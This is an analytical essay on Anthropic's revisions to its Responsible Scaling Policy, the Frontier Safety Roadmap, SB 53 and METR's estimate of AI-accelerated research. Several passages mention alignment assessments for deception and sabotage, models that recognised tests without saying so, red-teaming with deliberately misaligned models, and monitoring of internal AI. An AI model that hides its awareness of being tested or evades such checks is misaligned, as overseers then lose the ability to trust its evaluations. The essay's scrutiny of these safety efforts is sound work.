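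Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause before dropping it. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Someone who read only the 2023 policy could easily have overestimated how firm the promise was by 2026.

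### The dispute over broken trust

Some people had relied on the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused him of not having read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

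Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, was more apologetic. He supported version 3.0 but conceded that the company's early text and many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgment and had helped somewhat with recruiting. His admission is good evidence that Anthropic and its employees were partly to blame for readers' misunderstanding.

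Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. But he said he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of what employees had promised, or of people making major decisions because of those promises. When METR introduced these policies in 2023, it suggested including an exception for companies whose competitors raced ahead, but said that a company using the exception should state openly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thought such a warning would probably do little good while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous.

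#### Whether a revisable promise can bind

Habryka argued that Anthropic had never really committed to pausing if it could rewrite the policy whenever its leaders thought a pause was a bad idea. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that, as far as he could remember, AI companies had almost always broken expensive safety promises. This is not a systematic count, but the end of the pause commitment and OpenAI's missing compute both fit his claim.

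Karnofsky replied that changing the RSP had taken a year of hard work, so the company could not revise it at will. He wanted some resistance to changes, but less than he had encountered. He also wanted people to judge a revision by whether it improved the policy, and not to assume that loosening a commitment was wrong.

According to thezvi, commitments worked because people got angry when they were broken. He thought Karnofsky was treating that anger as another reason to stop making commitments. In a follow-up, he described the new policy as mostly a list of Anthropic's worries and plans, which readers had to trust the company to act on.

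In terms of the simple model, Karnofsky wants the reputational damage from reversal, R, to be low when a company has a good reason to change course. But Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in finding its own reasons convincing. An outside body could help by judging whether the evidence justifies a change before the company makes it.

#### Critics who agreed with the change

Habryka and thezvi both thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy once it was clear the company wouldn't follow it. They objected that Anthropic had made, and benefited from, a promise it was likely to break. Anthropic therefore lost some trust even among people who thought the reversal was the better choice, much as participants in an experiment trusted people less for abandoning a failing product.

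Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They preferred openness about Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they valued the new reports. They still thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks.

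They suggested that Anthropic promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals. This would be an input pledge, like the one OpenAI made for Superalignment, and it would need figures that outsiders could check.

Anthropic showed some restraint after dropping the pause commitment. In the reply thezvi reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger protections against their use for hacking and released them generally. He thought the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. thezvi cautions that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several of the decisions Amodei listed. Even if safety was the main reason, delaying a general release is easier than stopping the training of stronger models.

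### California's law and the second framework

Until 2026, Anthropic risked mainly its reputation if it broke the RSP. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can still make major changes to its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

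The law therefore makes it riskier to break a published rule, but rewriting one is still fairly easy. A million dollars is very little to a company the size of Anthropic, but an official finding that it had broken its own safety rules could do much more damage, especially with customers and regulators.

Anthropic meets these legal requirements with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic explains in version 3.0 of the RSP that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while laws such as SB 53 may define the term with specific thresholds. Having two documents lets Anthropic keep the RSP focused on the dangers it considers most important, and make ambitious promises in one document and legally safer ones in the other.

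Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker framework of this kind. He said it contained no binding rules for models used inside the company, which could be more capable than those on sale. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei defended the compliance framework and the changes in version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

SB 53 could encourage vaguer promises. Suppose a company is choosing between "we will test every model before any employee uses it" and "we will test models when appropriate". Before SB 53, the first promise would have won more trust at no legal risk. Now, if that promise is in the company's compliance framework, a single missed test could be a violation, while almost nothing would clearly violate the second. The company's lawyers will probably prefer the second. If only the compliance framework is enforceable,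 the company can put the first promise in a voluntary policy, and the state can do little if the company fails to test a model.

SB 53 still sets a minimum by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects, and publishing them lets outsiders compare companies. The law can't be why Anthropic started loosening the RSP, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change about seven months before California's governor signed it. It may have influenced the final wording, but there is no direct evidence of that.

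Other rules may still hold companies to a commitment like the one Anthropic dropped. A reader told Karnofsky that companies following the European Union's code of practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company still makes the first judgment about its own model.

Federal law could also change the incentive. In September 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that Congress should override state law only if it passes a very strong national standard. Cimino thought national rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei has since opposed broad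 federal preemption of state law.

### Whether the policy caused lock-in

There is unusually good evidence that the RSP affected research priorities. Karnofsky worked closely on the policy and named projects that received more attention because of it. Anthropic has officially said that the policy led it to develop better classifiers, and Thomas also thought the first version's approach led to misplaced priorities. But these accounts all come from inside the company, and none includes planning documents from the time. Anthropic also says that other companies have built similar classifiers for biological weapons, so it might have built some without the RSP.

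Showing that the evidence favoured different work is harder. It probably didn't in the case of the classifiers, since in 2026 Amodei could still give good reasons to keep them. Karnofsky's doubts about the security work are more serious, but nobody has published a comparison between protecting weights and improving ordinary security. The strongest evidence of a mistake concerns the three-month testing schedule, which Anthropic itself decided was taking too much of the evaluation teams' time.

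The year before version 3.0 provides the strongest evidence that Anthropic persisted with its existing work because of its commitment. Karnofsky started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and later said the old policy had been distorting work every day. Thomas recalled staff discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. If they were right about the harm, Anthropic continued some misdirected work for about a year after senior staff had noticed the problem.

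Lock-in doesn't explain the whole year's delay. Some of it would have occurred even with a private policy, because Anthropic needed time to write the new policy, consult staff and get the board's approval, which according to thezvi came only shortly before publication. No one has said how much longer it took because Anthropic feared the public reaction.

Karnofsky's account also supports the policy he wanted. Even his praise for the classifier work helps his case, because he attributes most of its success to a public goal that leaders supported, which version 3.0 keeps, rather than to the threat of a pause, which it drops. But he also admits his own mistakes, including his earlier emphasis on weights, so he wasn't simply blaming other people's policy.

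Anthropic could test part of Karnofsky's account by publishing how it divided its security staff before and after February 2026. If staff moved from protecting model weights to ordinary security, that would suggest the old policy had kept them on weight protection. If the division stayed the same, the commitment probably mattered less than he thought.

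## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and its record of revisions

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated goals in which the company logs each change and usually gives a reason. Outsiders had no such log for OpenAI's compute pledge or Anthropic's 2027 goal, so the Roadmap is the best available record of how a lab treats its research goals once work has begun.

### How the Roadmap works

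Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) describes the roadmap's goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and as "not hard commitments". Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. Anthropic wants the goals to act as a forcing function, and it concedes that the work they cover can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

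Anthropic gave a confidence level for four of the five February goals that it has since archived. It was "highly confident" of finishing a report on data retention but had only "moderate confidence" in a harder project to test its safeguards. These levels help readers judge a failure, because a company that misses a goal it called nearly certain has misjudged its own abilities. Missing a goal also damages the company's reputation less if it has already admitted that it might. But Anthropic gave no number for "moderate", and there are too few goals to show whether its confidence is well founded.

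Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" weakening its goals in cases where it "simply can't execute" them. It can therefore still drop a goal that no longer seems useful. It can also drop one that proves too hard, as long as it has tried to avoid doing so.

All of Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, receive the Roadmap without redactions, so they can check more than the public can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the company to discuss changed and missed goals in its regular Risk Reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the results were good.

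### The goals since February 2026

The table combines the Roadmap with Anthropic's archive of former goals. It gives confidence levels only for archived goals and uses a dash for goals still on the Roadmap.

| Goal | Original date | Stated confidence | Changes | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Completed, with two projects chosen |
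| Write a report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Completed March 29; Anthropic decided in May not to set a follow-up goal |
| Study isolated networks, Phase 1 (added in April) | May 15, 2026 | None | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype of provable inference (added in April) | September 30, 2026 | None | Renamed "inference verification" | "Broadly achieved" |
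| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | None | Declared complete July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, including alignment assessments | October 1, 2026 | Moderate for the training-data check and interpretability, high for the rest of the assessments | Rule on publishing updates reworded July 10 | Retired October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed October 6 |
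| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | – | None | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | – | None | Open |
| Make broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | – | Data-centre and platform security added October 19 | Open |
| Publish a proposal on embedded outside evaluators (added in October) | December 15, 2026 | – | None | Open |
| Publish a framework for targeting the pace of AI development (added in October) | January 15, 2027 | – | None | Open |

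Of the eight goals set in February, Anthropic considers four complete, has retired one and is still working on three. Two of the completed goals were easy, since they required only choosing projects and writing a report.

The jailbreak goal was harder. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It built an automated system and compared it with human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the outside programme took weeks or months. This is good evidence that Anthropic met its own goal, although the reported comparison left out chemical weapons, which the goal also covered.

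Provable inference was a plan to "sign" a model's outputs so that staff could verify which weights had produced them. This would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered a model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems and added signatures to all its internal model traffic. Adding them revealed one rare and harmless error. Anthropic renamed the project because "provable" suggested a narrower technique than the company thought necessary. The revision kept the goal's purpose but described the method more loosely.

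### The isolated-network project

An isolated network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop cannot use it to reach the models inside. Isolation also slows everyday work. Anthropic listed seven candidate projects in February and in April chose one of them, which was to build a very small version of a secure research environment to find out how much slower work would be.

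Phase 1, due on May 15, required only an inventory of the components Anthropic would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On May 5, the company moved the deadline to September 30 because it had assigned the relevant resources to its goal of broad security improvements. It also reported that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. It still planned to finish Phase 1, hoping for "a more confident and grounded view".

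A small feasibility study is a sensible response to doubts about feasibility. A strict critic could still call this lock-in, because Anthropic doubted the approach and continued anyway, even though it had said in April that it might drop the project after Phase 1. The case for lock-in would be much stronger if the study had shown isolated networks to be impractical and Anthropic had then spent heavily on building one.

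The delay had more to do with resources than with evidence against the project. Anthropic moved the resources to another safety goal, probably a worthwhile one, which covers the ordinary security that Karnofsky worried the company had neglected. That goal was not due until July 2027, while the delayed project was due within days, so the nearer deadline did little to keep the project on schedule.

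In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the isolated-network goal. It had built prototype environments to measure the effect on productivity, listed the controls it needed and started introducing them into its real systems. It had not focused on matching physical security, "in favor of other work".

That grade is somewhat generous, because Anthropic did less on physical security than it had described. The project's description had included physical controls since February, and they matter because someone who can enter the building may be able to connect a device to an isolated machine. However, Phase 1 itself required only an inventory and an analysis, and Anthropic went beyond that on computing by building working prototypes.

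Anthropic published no cost or timeline estimates, so outsiders can't tell how good the preliminary analysis was. It also didn't say whether the work had settled its doubts from May. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests it now considers at least part of the idea practical.

### Checking training data against the Constitution

Claude's Constitution is a public document describing the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Training could conflict with it, for instance by rewarding answers that flatter the user. In February Anthropic set a goal to check a representative sample of the data and rewards that shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. It wanted to catch any "egregious inconsistencies" with the Constitution that Claude itself could detect.

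Anthropic ran the check and found nothing its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the check routinely. It later repeated the check on a sample of training data and again found nothing.

Dropping the routine training-data check is the clearest case of Anthropic changing a goal because of evidence. The check duplicated other work, and staff could use the time for something else. Anthropic publicly dropped it within eight months of setting the training-data goal. Under the first RSP, the company took 13 months to relax a testing schedule that was interfering with other work.

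Finding nothing new is weaker evidence about the quality of the training data. Suppose Claude checked 10,000 of 10 million training examples and could recognise every serious violation. If it found none that the other reviews had missed, the 95 percent upper limit on such violations would be about 3 in 10,000 examples, or 3,000 in the whole set. The number could be higher if Claude failed to recognise some violations.

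Claude might also miss a violation because it had learned the same bad habit from similar data. Anthropic could test for this by planting a few hundred known violations in a sample and counting how many Claude found. It did not report such a test in its explanation for stopping the check. The Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 show that faulty examples can get through Anthropic's reviews, although this check was meant to find more serious violations than a badly translated question.

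Dropping the check also conflicts slightly with the RSP. Version 3.4 still includes using AI to find training data "out of line with the public Constitution" in the company's plans for much more capable AI. This is part of the wider goal of monitoring all critical AI development by January 2027, so Anthropic may bring back a similar check under another name.

### The retired alignment goal

The training-data check was one half of the "Upholding Claude's Constitution" goal. The other half concerned alignment assessments, in which Anthropic examines a model for unwanted tendencies such as deception or sabotage. The company said it would aim to use interpretability in these assessments in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The due date was October 1, 2026.

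That wording avoids a weakness of the 2027 goal because it excludes problems that behavioural tests also find. In the invented example of 40 planted flaws, only the six that interpretability alone detected would count. But Anthropic did not say how many extra findings would be "meaningful".

Anthropic had moderate confidence in the parts of the assessment that involved interpretability and high confidence in the rest. It warned that there might not be enough time to finish interpretability work on a new model before release. It also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were safe, probably by testing its methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. The assessments would cover some internal models as well as those on sale.

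Eighteen days after the due date, on October 19, Anthropic retired the whole goal "in its current form" while it considered "which goals are most effective for alignment". It promised to publish more of its thinking later.

#### What Anthropic did and did not claim

In its closing note, Anthropic says that interpretability has become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards include evidence from it. This shows regular use, but the goal was for interpretability to provide a meaningful signal beyond behavioural tests, and Anthropic doesn't say that it did.

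Anthropic could probably have argued for that claim by citing its findings on models that recognised tests without saying so. So retiring the goal is not good evidence that interpretability had failed, and Anthropic gave no sign that it had found a better method.

Anthropic was more direct about red-teaming, saying it had tested its arguments using deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It didn't explain why it fell short of this part of the goal. The researchers might have lacked time, found the exercises uninformative or moved to more urgent work.

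Anthropic marked other former goals as completed but marked this one as retired, without calling it met or missed. It deserves credit for that, since it could have pointed to the system cards and claimed success. But because the goal combined several promises, Anthropic could retire them all at once, including the interpretability work, for which it gave no specific reason. Grading each promise separately would have been more informative.

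The one specific promise that remains is to keep the public Constitution up to date. Anthropic originally planned to publish changes within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it reworded this so that the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new version. If the company revises the Constitution on March 1 and deploys the resulting model on July 1, the first wording suggests publication by May 30, and the second allows until September 29. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new rule has a sensible purpose, to match the public text to the models in use, but readers of the old wording could reasonably have expected revisions sooner.

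By November 24, Anthropic had not added a new alignment goal, so the Roadmap had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment. The company nevertheless continued to publish alignment assessments.

### Reasons for the revisions

Anthropic's explanations make some changes easier to judge than others. It stopped the routine training-data check because of evidence. Evidence also appears to have led it to broaden its approach to verifying outputs. It postponed the isolated-network study because of competition for resources, which is probably also why it did little on physical controls. The company acknowledged putting other work first in both of these cases.

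It is unclear why Anthropic retired the alignment goal. "Reflecting on which goals are most effective" could mean that Anthropic learned something about alignment research, or that the work was behind schedule and nobody wanted to set another date. The decision not to set a second data-retention goal is also hard to interpret. Anthropic said it was already working on a major data-retention project and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish it. If so, a public date would have added little, but outsiders cannot see those processes.

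Even an evidence-based explanation may be incomplete. An understaffed team will more readily accept a finding that its work is redundant, and people tend to search harder for reasons to stop work they already want to stop. Because Anthropic grades itself, outsiders would need internal plans or an independent reviewer to separate the influence of the evidence from that of staffing or a wish to stop.

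Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be far from fully automating it. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR's later work suggests that AI was already speeding up research in this way.

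### The automated research threshold

Versions 3.0 and 3.4 of the RSP both list things that Anthropic plans to have done by the time AI can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams, and several of these are Roadmap goals. In the Roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that its models would reach this level "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have accomplished most of the Roadmap's goals by then.

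Version 3.4, from July 2026, gives two ways to reach the AI research threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic has to compare the new rate with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research.

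Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which squares the factor by which Anthropic's effective computing power grows each year. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more chips together normally multiply effective computing power by 9 each year, so double the rate would multiply it by 81.

This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because experiments may still have to wait for chips. METR found that employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those estimates came from informal polls and interviews, so they are weak evidence for a specific number. Even accurate estimates would not imply that progress was 12 times as fast.

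#### What METR found

Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and conducted about 15 interviews. It published its report on November 5.

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, using an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. According to excerpts reproduced by thezvi, the newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

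Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR got 1.97 when it analysed the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was true on that estimate, but a reader could easily have assumed that the company was further from its own threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

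#### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the RSP that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her case depends on more than the index, because the index's confidence interval includes values well below 2. The automation condition is easier to meet, because Anthropic needs to find only that automation is a plausible cause.

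The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which can produce a single jump in ability. He argued that, with the jump treated separately, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with its rivals instead of its own past, perhaps because it was catching up with them.

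Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that test scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that Shlegeris considered stronger, only the part that Ord criticised. METR's finding also covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most research.

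Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others accelerate. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company would publish its own analysis, including its position under the RSP, "in the coming weeks". Anthropic does not appear to have published it by late November.

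Anthropic has apparently answered the main question in its latest IPO filing. Rodriguez reports that the company says there that it has crossed the line, based on its current rate of progress and what it expects from its next models. It adds only that it is evaluating the implications. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, and this offering would value Anthropic at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Even so, investors may welcome faster progress, so Anthropic may not have been reluctant to make the admission.

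#### What the Roadmap had delivered by then

The table shows how far Anthropic had got with its plans for the threshold.

| Planned by the threshold | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security projects | Anthropic considers two complete, with little work on physical controls |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Alignment assessments using interpretability and red-teaming | Assessments continue, but Anthropic has retired the goal |
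| Internal jailbreak testing better than the outside programme | Complete |
| Risk Reports with outside review | METR reviewed public and private versions of the August report |

Anthropic had done much of what it planned, but two of the gaps concern AI systems working inside the company. If AI is responsible for a large part of the acceleration, Anthropic needs to know what those systems are doing and whether it can trust them. The company reached the threshold sooner than it had expected, and the Roadmap's dates don't automatically move earlier when AI progress speeds up, so Anthropic could meet the original deadline for its monitoring goal and still be several weeks late.

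Anthropic planned to complete projects exploring security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. Achieving that security is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic has promised to meet only in limited circumstances. Rodriguez wants Anthropic to keep its commitments, but she takes them to include achieving this security, which is more than Anthropic promised.

The policy requires one form of outside review when a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic must then give at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise the company's reasoning, redactions and conduct, but cannot reveal confidential information.

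The Risk Report after August's is due by February 2027 and must cover changes to the Roadmap, including the retired alignment goal.
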